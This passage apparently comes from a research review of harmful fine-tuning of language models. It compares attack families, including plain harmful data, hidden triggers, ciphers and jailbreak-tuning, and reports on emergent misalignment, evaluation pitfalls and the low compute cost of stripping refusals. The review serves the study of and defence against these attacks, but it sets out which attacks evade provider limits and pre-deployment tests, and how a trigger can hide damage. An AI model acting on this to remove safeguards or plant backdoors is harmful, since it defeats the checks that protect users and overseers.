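If the training data contain no harmful examples, the harmful ratio is zero and the first-order estimate of harmful progress reduces to

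$$\eta\,T\,(g_h\cdot g_b)$$

The effect on the harmful loss then depends on whether the harmless gradient $g_b$ points the same way as the harmful gradient $g_h$. For the sentiment task in *Booster*, the dot product of the two was apparently slightly negative, since the harmful loss went up. For other tasks, *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* found that the gradient for learning the task conflicts with the one for preserving safety, so learning the task tends to weaken refusals.

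Qi and colleagues reported the first well-known cases in 2023. They trained for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers, and on LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to train models to discuss images. For Llama-2-7B-Chat they used the officially recommended settings. The table shows the share of responses with the highest harm rating before and after fine-tuning.

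| Model | Alpaca | Dolly | LLaVA-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% | Not applicable |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% | 0% → 18.8% |

The damage seemed consistently greater for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. It also built up more slowly than with harmful data. Roughly 390 updates on Alpaca (about 50,000 examples in batches of 128) brought Llama-2 to 16%, while six updates on harmful examples at the same learning rate brought it to 88%.

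### Which harmless examples do the damage

Individual examples can differ greatly from the dataset average. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson selected the harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations or gradients, and found that training on a small set of them weakened refusals. Selecting examples by gradient amounts to choosing those with the largest $g_h\cdot g_b$, so the result is roughly what the estimate predicts. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites this and related work for the claim that 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety.

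Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, retested such a set of 100 on newer models and found much less damage. They propose judging training examples instead by whether the aligned model would have refused the request. Aligned models refuse some harmless requests because their wording resembles that of harmful ones. Training a model to answer these requests replaces refusals with compliance, as harmful fine-tuning does, even though the requests and answers are harmless.

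To test this, they built a dataset of harmless requests that the aligned model tended to refuse, each paired with an ordinary helpful answer. A classifier flagged none of the examples as harmful. The table gives the average harm rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, of the model's answers to one set of harmful requests after 300 updates.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
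| Ordinary Alpaca examples | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 100 harmless examples chosen for resemblance to harmful ones | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Harmless requests that the model tended to refuse | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

Training on wrongly refused requests did by far the most damage of any harmless data, but much less than training on openly harmful data. Refusal matching would have hidden that difference, because it counted 94% of the Llama-3.1-8B model's responses as successful attacks even though their average rating was only 2.82.

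A second experiment kept the source examples and answers fixed and varied only how strongly the requests provoked refusals. Before training, the aligned Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in four versions of a 100-example dataset. After training, the harm ratings were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.00 for the original requests. Each version had one run, so the overall trend is more reliable than the differences between successive versions.

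Training on requests that the aligned model refused did not always make it much more compliant with harmful requests. In one comparison, the model initially refused 94% of one set of requests and 91% of another, but after training on each set, the attack success rates were 5% and 69% respectively. A predictable surface feature had triggered the refusals in the first set, and Wang and colleagues think the model learned to ignore that feature without becoming more compliant in general. This may also help explain why ordinary datasets rarely do severe damage, since they contain few requests that the model refuses, and those few may be easy to distinguish from the rest.

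The dataset also helps separate the effect of the number of damaging examples from the effect of their share. Fine-tuning on 500 damaging examples and 500 ordinary Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 15%, while 1,000 damaging examples and 1,000 dialogue summaries gave 86%. The number of damaging examples doubled while their share stayed at 50%, but the other data also changed, so the number may not fully explain the increase.

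Wang and colleagues' key control failed. They paired the same requests with refusals and expected the model to stay safe, but it did so only by refusing most harmless requests too. One version refused all 200 harmless requests and a more varied one refused 66.5% of them. The researchers accept that this leaves the question unresolved. Their comparison of weight changes is also weak support. They compared the 5% of selected weights where their data and the matched ordinary data had the most different effects. On these weights, the changes from their data were slightly more similar to those from harmful training than the changes from the ordinary data were. The cosine similarities were 0.13 against 0.04 for one harmful dataset and 0.23 against 0.20 for another.

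### Why studies of harmless data disagree

Ordinary Alpaca data clearly damaged Llama-2 in 2023 but did almost no damage to the three newer models in the table. Murphy and colleagues (2025) also found only limited damage from harmless data alone, and it was nearly uniform across the learning rates and numbers of epochs they tested. The studies differ in too many ways for a single cause to explain the disagreement, but some possible causes explain it better than others.

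The first candidate is the learning rate, and the evidence on it conflicts. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of batches combined into each update and the number of epochs. With ordinary settings, 15.96% of responses to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase. The best settings cut this to 4.62% and raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, the same approach cut the share of responses without a refusal phrase from 18.46% to 8.08% but slightly lowered the MT-Bench score. Lower learning rates and larger batches helped even when the model trained for more epochs to compensate, so the gain didn't come just from learning less.

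They conclude that poor optimisation causes much of the damage that others had blamed on harmless data. The evidence is good for Llama-2 but weaker for other models. After the training settings were tuned, a Qwen model still failed to refuse 13.3% of harmful requests (down from 63.5%) and a Phi model 18.3% (down from 49.0%). Tuning the settings also made Llama-2 answer fewer harmless but suspicious-looking requests, 74.8% instead of 80.5%. Picking the best of many runs probably makes these results look slightly better than they are.

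Learning rate and batch size can't explain why Wang and colleagues found so little damage from Alpaca. Their learning rate was five times Qi and colleagues', and their batches held 4 examples instead of 128. Both differences should have increased the damage. However, they used LoRA, which did less damage than full fine-tuning in Kim and colleagues' tests (3.72% on the Dolly task).

The amount of data is a more likely explanation. The runs in the table used at most about 1,000 examples, while the full dataset has 50,000. The aligned Llama-3.1-8B refused 3% of a sample of ordinary Alpaca requests. At that rate, 1,000 examples would include about 30 that train the model to answer requests it would have refused, and 50,000 would include about 1,500. A classifier in Wang and colleagues' audit also flagged 0.6% of Alpaca examples as harmful, which would come to about 300 in the full dataset. Some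 of those flags are surely mistakes, but 100 harmful examples can be enough to remove most refusals. Nobody seems to have tested whether these two small groups of examples explain the 2023 results, which would only require removing them and repeating the training.

The content of the dataset matters. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 on samples of ORCA, another instruction dataset, matched in size to Dolly and Alpaca. The resulting models failed to refuse 0.0% and 0.19% of harmful requests, respectively, and did as well or better on MT-Bench. ORCA was more similar to a collection of safety examples than the other datasets were, but its similarity was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Kim and colleagues consider far too low to explain the result.

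In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own. Training on these answers did much less harm, which suggests that the damage comes from new material and not from updating the weights. The result also fits the account of Wang and colleagues, because a model trained on its own answers is never trained to comply with a question it would have refused.

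The prompt template, meaning the standing instructions and formatting around each request, may explain some of the disagreement. Qi and colleagues tested each model with the standing instructions used in its training, and their 10-example dataset designed to weaken refusals brought Llama-2-7B-Chat to 72.1%. Kim and colleagues got 45.8% from the same dataset and model. Wang and colleagues, who tested every model in one fixed way, saw ratings of only 1.00 to 1.26 out of 5 on newer models. The judges and training settings also differed, so these results don't isolate the template's effect, but a test with a different template could easily miss behaviour that training tied to the original.

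Some of the disagreement is about measurement. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on five harmless datasets with four LoRA configurations, and tested them after each of five epochs. Safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then recovered, for reasons they couldn't identify. A classifier flagged 5.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses before training, and between 3.6% and 7.8% at the most accurate checkpoint for each of four tasks. Training Qwen3-4B on maths problems lowered its figure from 27.0% to 8.5%.

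After training on multiple-choice science questions, the same Qwen model answered nearly everything with a single letter, including harmful requests. The classifier often labelled the letter unsafe, which inflated the model's measured rate of unsafe answers to 48.7%. Even when answers were coherent, the result could depend on which harmful requests were used. After training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of requests and less safe on another.

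Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, start from the view that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety". In their theory, the size of the trade-off depends on the similarity of the data, the overlap in context and the shape of the loss around the aligned model. The ORCA results and some of the Qwen results are hard to reconcile with "inevitably", but they fit the idea that the loss of safety varies with the data. For a business that fine-tunes a recent model on ordinary data with moderate settings, the damage is probably small. But the exceptions are large and hard to predict from the data, so the business still needs to test the finished model.

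### Narrow bad data and broad misbehaviour

Training data can also be harmful without containing any harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that training a model to write code with hidden security flaws could make it give malicious or hostile answers to unrelated questions. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, differs from harmful fine-tuning because the model behaves badly without being asked to, rather than complying with a harmful request.

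*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment by varying the share of incorrect examples in files of 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples (1,500) were incorrect. With insecure code, it took 75% (4,500). Murphy and colleagues, by contrast, removed most refusals with 10 harmful examples in 5,000. A plausible reason for the difference is that harmful fine-tuning only has to release behaviour that alignment was suppressing, while a model has to generalise a long way to get from bad code to hostility.

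At 5% bad data, the misalignment score was still zero, but a feature inside the model that the researchers associate with a toxic persona had already become more active. The score may therefore miss the early stages of the change.

The thresholds also depend on how the models are prompted in the test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed the insecure code with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation and tested the models with standing instructions about coding. With only 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. At 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. When the test resembled the training, the share of bad data therefore made little difference for GPT-4o. Staying below a threshold of 25% or 75% bad data doesn't guarantee that a model is safe.

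Emergent misalignment may also occur without malicious data. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models trained on unusual but non-malicious preferences, either aesthetic or scatological. A judge rated 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned after the aesthetic training and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after the scatological training. Another study had found a similar rate (4.0%) after training on deliberately bad code. The rates alone don't show whether harmless data can cause the effect or whether the judge counts merely strange answers as misaligned.

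## How different kinds of attack compare

With plenty of harmful data and training, every common kind of harmful fine-tuning makes an aligned model comply with most harmful requests, and the attacks' harm scores are similar. With very little of either, every kind does little damage. The attacks differ mainly between these extremes, where jailbreak-tuning usually needs fewer harmful examples and less training than the others to remove refusals.

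### Four families of attack

Researchers mostly classify these attacks by what, if anything, the attacker adds to the harmful requests in the training data. The attacker then adds the same thing to the requests at test time.

| Family | What the requests carry | Effect of the same wording on a model without harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful fine-tuning | Nothing extra | Not applicable |
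| Fixed trigger | A set phrase or passage unrelated to the request | Little or none |
| Changed style or language | An instruction about the tone, language or encoding of the answer | Little for style; a new language or cipher sometimes gets past refusals |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Wording meant to overcome refusal | Sometimes gets past refusals, usually with limited success |

Murphy and colleagues use "jailbreak-tuning" for every row of the table except the first. Here the term covers only the last row, which they call "competing objectives" because the wording makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to refuse.

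Trigger attacks, unlike the rest, can be meant to hide the damage. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested a version designed so that the model refuses as usual until the trigger appears. An attacker can use either full fine-tuning or LoRA with any kind of attack.

### When data or training is scarce

The best evidence on which attacks stay effective with few resources comes from a grid of experiments by Murphy and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They compared plain harmful fine-tuning, one trigger and two jailbreak wordings, with harmless data as a baseline. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% or 2% were harmful. They trained at five learning rates and measured the StrongREJECT score after each of five epochs.

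Each attack on each model has 20 combinations of harmful ratio and learning rate, and 100 scores. The harmful count ranges from 10 to 100, and the number of exposures from 10 to 500.

The four attacks did similarly little harm when the ratio, the learning rate and the number of epochs were all low, and were similarly close to the maximum when all three were high. Between these extremes, the two jailbreak wordings produced harmful models first, with one usually ahead of the other. The trigger and plain harmful fine-tuning followed, in an order that varied.

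The result matters most for fine-tuning services. Someone who holds a model's weights can add data and epochs until the kind of attack hardly matters, but a customer whose provider screens the data and limits the settings may only reach the middle of the grid, where the kind of attack matters a lot. A provider that tests its limits only against plain harmful fine-tuning could therefore set them too loosely.

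The grid includes no style or language attack and only two models, both with about 8 billion parameters. Murphy and colleagues also rank the attacks without measuring how much of one is equivalent to another, such as how many plain harmful examples it takes to match the effect of one that carries jailbreak wording.

### Results on hosted models

Murphy and colleagues tried a wider range of attacks on GPT-4, an older and much larger model. The table gives their results at a harmful ratio of 0.5%, which would be 25 harmful examples in a dataset of the usual size. Each range covers the scores after three, four and five epochs.

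| Attack on GPT-4 | Share of requests refused | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful fine-tuning | 88–95% | 0.03–0.06 |
| Fixed trigger | 68–69% | 0.22–0.25 |
| Cipher | 40–53% | 0.20–0.26 |
| Jailbreak-tuning | 41–52% | 0.36–0.45 |
| Changed style | 26–39% | 0.46–0.55 |

At this ratio, plain harmful fine-tuning barely affected GPT-4, while every attack that added something to the requests did substantial harm. The ranking of attacks differs from the grid's in two ways. First, the trigger was clearly more effective than plain harmful fine-tuning here, but had no consistent advantage on the 8-billion-parameter models. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model explains this difference. Second, the style instruction, which doesn't confront refusals, scored higher than the jailbreak wording after every epoch. That lead is tentative, because each score has a sampling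 error of roughly 0.05 with about 60 test requests, and repeated measurements during training are not independent.

GPT-4 refused about as often after the cipher attack as after jailbreak-tuning, but its score was little more than half as high because its answers were worse. The judge rated them about 2 out of 5 for convincingness, compared with 4 for the jailbreak-tuned model's answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed unable to learn the cipher at all. Such attacks depend on how well a model writes in the unusual language or code, so Murphy and colleagues expect them to become more dangerous as models improve.

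Jailbreak-tuning did best overall in the paper's main comparison on hosted models, at a ratio of 2% and three epochs. With 95% confidence, it was the most effective attack on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, among the top two on Claude 3 Haiku, and among the top three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Other additions could also produce large gains. On GPT-4o, plain harmful fine-tuning scored about 0.35, and adding a style instruction at least doubled that score.

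In the GPT-4 experiments, the advantage of jailbreak-tuning over plain fine-tuning also depended on the amount of harmful data. With no harmful examples, jailbreak-tuning scored at most 0.01 higher, so the jailbreak wording had almost no effect by itself. With 0.5% harmful data, the lead was 0.32 to 0.39. With 2%, it was 0.51 after three epochs but only 0.24 after four and 0.27 after five. This narrowing is consistent with plain harmful fine-tuning catching up, although the lead at 1.5% shrank much less.

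### TamperBench and abundant data

TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues' benchmark, tests attacks under conditions that favor the attacker far more. All the training data is harmful, and each result is the attacker's best from 40 trials, excluding any that exceed the limit on lost capability. The table gives the averages over the 21 models.

| Attack | Weights trained | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning | LoRA | 0.84 |
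| Plain harmful fine-tuning | All | 0.82 |
| Plain harmful fine-tuning | LoRA | 0.81 |
| Fixed trigger | LoRA | 0.79 |
| Changed language (French) | All | 0.76 |
| Changed style | LoRA | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning again ranked first and was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, but its lead over plain harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, the closest comparison, was only 0.03. Style and trigger attacks were slightly less harmful than plain harmful fine-tuning, whereas on GPT-4 they were more harmful.

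The amount of training probably explains why the scores are so close. TamperBench uses batches of 16 and runs of 16 to 1,024 steps. With purely harmful data, the shortest run has 256 exposures, about half the maximum in Murphy and colleagues' grid, and the longest has 16,384, about 33 times that maximum. Most of the benchmark therefore uses more exposures than the range in which the grid showed large differences. When Hossain and colleagues weakened their plain LoRA attack, it did much less harm.

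Eight of the 21 models in the averages are base models, which have had little or no training to refuse, although some refuse anyway. Another five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different defences. Ranking first on 14 of the 21 models is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary aligned models than 14 independent wins would be.

### Differences between models

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average score across malicious attacks ranged from 0.82 to 0.85, and the worst-case score from 0.86 to 0.90. At that size, model family made very little difference to how harmful an attacker could make the model.

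Hossain and colleagues did find a difference between base models and their post-trained versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. Which of the two scores higher depends on the model family. The table shows scores averaged over malicious attacks. They come from the smaller of the two StrongREJECT graders, which gives lower scores than the one used for the results above.

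| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training made Qwen3 slightly less harmful after an attack and Llama 3 more harmful. Surviving refusals explain little of this. After the attacks, the post-trained Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters refused 15% of requests and its base version refused 9%, but at 8 billion parameters the figures were 11% and 10%. The base and post-trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters both refused 10%, and the post-trained one scored higher because its answers were slightly more specific and convincing. Post-training had apparently taught it to follow instructions better,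 and it kept that skill after the attacks removed most of its refusals.

Tests on two larger models used 30 trials per attack. After plain harmful fine-tuning with LoRA on only 64 examples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion version. After jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen3 models scored 0.88 and 0.89.

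These results provide no evidence that larger models are better protected. They don't establish that larger models are more vulnerable either, because the smaller models were trained on a different and larger set of harmful examples, and larger models tend to write better answers. For Qwen3, jailbreak-tuning scored 0.08 higher than plain harmful fine-tuning at 8 billion parameters and 0.02 higher at 32 billion. With one model at each size, this drop could be due to chance.

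### What convergence means

When different attacks get similar scores, they may have put the model into the same internal state. The scores may also have reached the maximum, or picking the best of many trials may have hidden the differences.

The evidence mostly suggests that different attacks do not leave a model in the same state. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, using 10 examples for each. They used plain harmful fine-tuning and the identity-shifting attack of Qi and colleagues, which trains the model to take on the identity of an obedient assistant without using explicitly harmful examples. Both resulting models scored about 4.5 out of 5 for harm.

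Leong and colleagues then tested whether the activations at each layer still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The identity-shifted model separated them almost exactly as the original model did, so it complied with requests that it still represented as harmful at every layer. After plain harmful fine-tuning, the separation dropped sharply in the upper layers, so that model partly lost the signal before producing its answer.

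In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found similar contrasts across a wider range of methods. They removed refusals from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by supervised harmful fine-tuning, by reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, and by editing the weights to suppress the refusal direction. All three methods brought both models close to the maximum harm score on two sets of requests. But the supervised attack cut Llama's accuracy on school maths problems from 76.9% to 2.4%, while the other two left it at about 77%. When they restored the original refusal direction, the edited models recovered many of their refusals, the reinforcement-learning models recovered some, and the supervised models recovered almost none.

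The three Qwen models also responded differently when the researchers asked them to reflect on safety standards before answering. The reinforcement-learning model's harm score fell from 5.0 to 1.0, but the supervised model's fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that supervised fine-tuning leaves models unresponsive to such reminders. Their Llama results don't support this, because the supervised model's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly more than the reinforcement-learning model's, which fell from 5.0 to 2.7.

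Their other comparisons also need some caution, because they didn't match the methods for learning rate or number of updates and they report no repeat runs with other random seeds. They also had to train the supervised models for longer to reach comparable harm, which probably caused some of the lost capability. *Token Buncher* (2025) found the same trade-off in other models. Supervised attacks did more harm at high learning rates but badly damaged capability, while reinforcement learning did more harm and preserved capability.

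None of these studies included jailbreak-tuning. The most direct evidence on it comes from Murphy and colleagues, who trained GPT-4 with jailbreak wording and then tested it without that wording. GPT-4 remained about as safe on plain requests as it was before. A model that has lost its refusals through plain harmful fine-tuning answers those requests, so the two attacks must leave models in different states, even if the models score similarly on each attack's own test.

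There is good evidence that the quality of answers is close to a ceiling. After the malicious attacks in TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% of requests on average, and its responses averaged 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. The StrongREJECT formula then gives 0.9 × (0.955 + 0.938) / 2 = 0.85, which matches the reported score. The two ratings have little room to rise, so most of any further increase in the score would have to come from fewer refusals.

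Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing jailbreak-tuning as "virtually topping out" their evaluation. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) adds a stricter judge for fine-tuned models, because these models' answers can imitate the structure of harmful content without containing anything usable.

A different test can also reveal differences between methods that the first one missed. Kabir and Tiganj's three Llama models all scored close to 5 on the original requests. On another set of requests, the supervised model complied with 46%, the edited one with 78% and the reinforcement-learning one with 81%. Counting only the answers that passed a validity check lowered these shares to 31%, 60% and 66%. For Qwen, the three methods stayed close on this test too, producing valid harmful answers to 54% to 56% of requests.

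Picking the best trial also hides how easily an attack succeeds. Suppose one attack reaches 0.85 with 75% of randomly chosen settings and another with 5%. In 40 trials, the less reliable attack has an 87% chance of reaching 0.85 at least once, so the two will usually look equal. In five trials, its chance falls to 23%, while the other attack is still almost certain to succeed. A search that learns from earlier trials, as TamperBench's does, would hide the difference even more.

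Picking the best result for each attack can also favour the attack that works with more settings, for the same reason that picking the best checkpoint overstates the harm. If each score has a random error of 0.03, the best of 30 equally good trials would score up to about 0.04 higher on average than the best of three. That could account for some of jailbreak-tuning's lead of 0.03.

However, selecting the best runs can't fully explain the convergence, because the attacks also converge at the highest settings in Murphy and colleagues' grid, which involved no such selection. Probably, enough harmful training of any kind removes nearly all the refusals a test can detect, and the score can't distinguish between the answers that follow. Refusals therefore offer little protection against an attacker with ample data and many trials, but the attacks may still differ in the resources they need, the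 damage they do to the model and the usefulness of the answers they produce.

### Why jailbreak wording might help

One hypothesis is that jailbreak wording makes compliance more likely before training begins, which leaves the model less to learn. Suppose again that an aligned model gives a compliant first word a probability of 0.001. To raise that probability to 0.5, training has to raise the word's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, from −6.9 to 0. If jailbreak wording has already raised the probability to 0.1, the log-odds start at −2.2 and need less than a third of that increase. Each exposure would still raise them by almost as much.

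This would reproduce the pattern in the grid. Neither attack would make the model start to comply after a few weak updates, both would after many strong ones, and only the attack with the head start would in between.

Murphy and colleagues found that the better a jailbreak wording worked as a prompt on the original model, the more harmful the model tended to become when they used the same wording in fine-tuning. The correlation held when they left out wordings that scored zero as prompts, but they warn that they have few data points, especially for wordings that work well as prompts. The correlation could also come mainly from differences between families of attack, if jailbreak wordings do better than ciphers on both measures for some other reason, such as producing clearer answers.

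Research on inoculation prompting, which addresses a different problem, offers indirect support. Developers who have to train on flawed data add a prompt that asks for the flaw, hoping the model won't show it once the prompt is removed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) assume that training brings a trait to the level the data rewards, regardless of the prompt. If the prompt already produces most of the trait, training then has little left to change. As this predicts, prompts that drew out the bad behaviour more strongly before training left less of it afterwards.

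The link is harder to check when the original model refuses. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to draw out the bad behaviour, perhaps for that reason. The same difficulty affects the correlation for jailbreak-tuning. A wording that raises the probability of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in a hundred has brought the model much closer to complying, but it still scores close to zero because the model refuses nearly every time. A better test would measure the loss on compliant answers before training, with and without the wording, and check whether the difference predicts the harm after training.

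The hypothesis also does not easily explain the effect of triggers and style instructions. Both achieve little as prompts, so they should provide little head start, yet fine-tuning with either made GPT-4 much more harmful than plain fine-tuning did. They may help by giving the model a distinctive cue for when to comply. If so, harmless examples that lack the cue would do little to counteract what the model learns, as with the trigger phrases in the pretraining experiments. Jailbreak wording could provide both a cue and a head start, but Murphy and colleagues say they don't know why adding it has so large an effect.

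### Testing with the wording used in training

Researchers normally test a jailbreak-tuned model with the wording it was trained on, so its score may reflect a learned response to that wording more than a general loss of refusals. Murphy and colleagues separated these two effects in GPT-4 by varying the wording in both training and testing.

| Harmful examples in training | Plain test requests | Test requests with jailbreak wording |
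|---|---|---|
| Plain | Some harm | More harm |
| With jailbreak wording | Little effect | Most harm |

Part of the advantage came from using the jailbreak wording at test time, which also made the model trained without it more harmful. Training with the wording increased the harm further, but only for requests that included it, so the wording also worked as a trigger.

The ranking is still a valid measure of misuse, because an attacker who writes the requests can always include the jailbreak wording, but it doesn't measure what an ordinary user would encounter. Jailbreak-tuned GPT-4 would probably look safe in a check that used only plain requests, so a provider that tests fine-tuned models before deployment needs to vary the wording of its test requests.

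The harmful behaviour may not depend on exact wording. Another paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code under a prompt that asked for malice. The models rarely misbehaved by default, but prompts similar to the training prompt brought the behaviour back, and prompts that only mentioned writing code, even secure code, did so to some extent. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the best predictor of whether a behaviour returned was how closely a prompt reproduced the model's internal state from training, rather than how similar it was in wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one model family. If jailbreak-tuned models behave the same way, some requests could trigger the harmful behaviour without any of the original wording.

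Not every attack of this kind depends on its wording. When Leong and colleagues tested their identity-shifting attack without its standing instructions, the harm score hardly changed. Every training example had included those instructions, so nothing taught the model to behave differently without them. In the GPT-4 datasets, most examples were harmless and presumably lacked the jailbreak wording, so the wording was a reliable sign of when to comply. If that explains the difference, jailbreak-tuning on purely harmful data, as in TamperBench, should also weaken refusals of plain requests. Testing those models without the jailbreak wording would show whether it does.

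## What compute limits change

Compute hardly limits harmful fine-tuning of a model with about 8 billion parameters. One run takes minutes on a single GPU, and a search over dozens of settings costs tens of dollars. The main difficulty is memory for the largest open-weight models, and data for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. An attacker pays to train the model, search for good settings, prepare data and run the finished model, and these costs grow for different reasons.

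### One training run

A common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. In the forward pass, each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ operations. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many, because the program has to work out how the loss depends on both the activations and the weights. The approximation leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which is small when the examples are short.

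Murphy and colleagues trained their open-weight models for five epochs on 5,000 examples, so each model processed 25,000 examples. If these averaged 300 tokens (an assumption), $D$ is 7.5 million, and for a model with 8 billion parameters

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (7.5\times10^{6}) = 3.6\times10^{17}$$

An H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Real programs run well below that rate. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run takes 15 minutes.

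Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta reported for Llama 3, would take two million times as many operations as fine-tuning it. This is the ratio of the token counts, since the number of parameters cancels out. On the same GPU, pretraining would take 57 years. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the pretrained model without paying for that computation.

Instead of attacking an aligned model, an attacker can train a base model to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, list three projects that did this, using between 500 and 2,560 GPU-hours. Their own attacks used between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours. They conclude that attackers would rather fine-tune an aligned model. That seems right, but at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, training a base model this way costs about $1,500 to $7,700, which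 wouldn't stop a well-funded attacker.

### Reported costs

Murphy and colleagues report that their open-weight jobs took 15 minutes on average on H100s. This matches the estimate exactly, which is partly luck, since longer examples or several GPUs per job would change the comparison by a factor of two or more. Still, the match suggests that the estimate has the right order of magnitude. At $3 an hour, 15 minutes on one GPU costs 75 cents.

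Their jobs on hosted models cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. With three epochs on 5,000 examples, that is about 0.33 cents per example processed. In 2023, Qi and colleagues paid less than $0.20 to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples for five epochs, or less than 0.4 cents per example processed. The models and example lengths differed, but the 2023 attack probably cost so little mainly because its dataset was tiny.

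An attack can also take little of the attacker's time. Murphy and colleagues say they needed 10 minutes of engineering, and less than an hour in total, to make a version of GPT-4.1 that no longer refused, not counting the earlier research behind the method.

### Searching for settings

An attacker who doesn't know which settings will work has to pay for several runs. TamperBench's 40 trials per attack would take about 10 hours at 15 minutes each and cost $30 in GPU time. On a hosted model at $50 a job, 40 trials would cost $2,000 and take 60 to 160 hours if run one after another.

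Murphy and colleagues ran a grid of 160 attacks on two open-weight models, which took about 40 GPU-hours if each run used one GPU. The same grid on hosted models would have cost around $8,000. They cut short their tests of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro because of the cost. Price therefore limits how much an attacker can search using a fine-tuning service, though this limit is weak for an organisation. Each extra trial also gives the provider another dataset and model to inspect.

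Published settings shorten the search but don't remove the need for it, because they don't transfer well between studies.

### Preparing data and running the model

Supervised attacks need harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which attackers can get in either of two ways without much compute. They can use existing research datasets, which contain thousands of such pairs, as Feng and colleagues did. They can also generate the answers with another model whose refusals have already been removed, as Liu and colleagues did for their 64 requests.

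Running the finished model takes about $2N$ operations per token. The 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations used for training would be enough to generate about 22 million tokens, or 45,000 answers of 500 tokens. An attacker who uses the model heavily will eventually use more GPU time running it than training it, and will reach that point before 45,000 answers because a GPU works less efficiently when it generates text one token at a time.

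A limit on training compute would have to stop every capable attacker to keep a harmful fine-tuned model out of circulation. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and redistribute an open-weight model. Once one person shares a fine-tuned copy, other users need only enough compute to run it.

### What LoRA saves

LoRA reduces memory use much more than it reduces computation. Training still has to backpropagate through every layer, and LoRA skips only the gradients of the frozen weights, which take about $2N$ of the $6N$ operations per token. With LoRA, the 15-minute run would take about 10 minutes.

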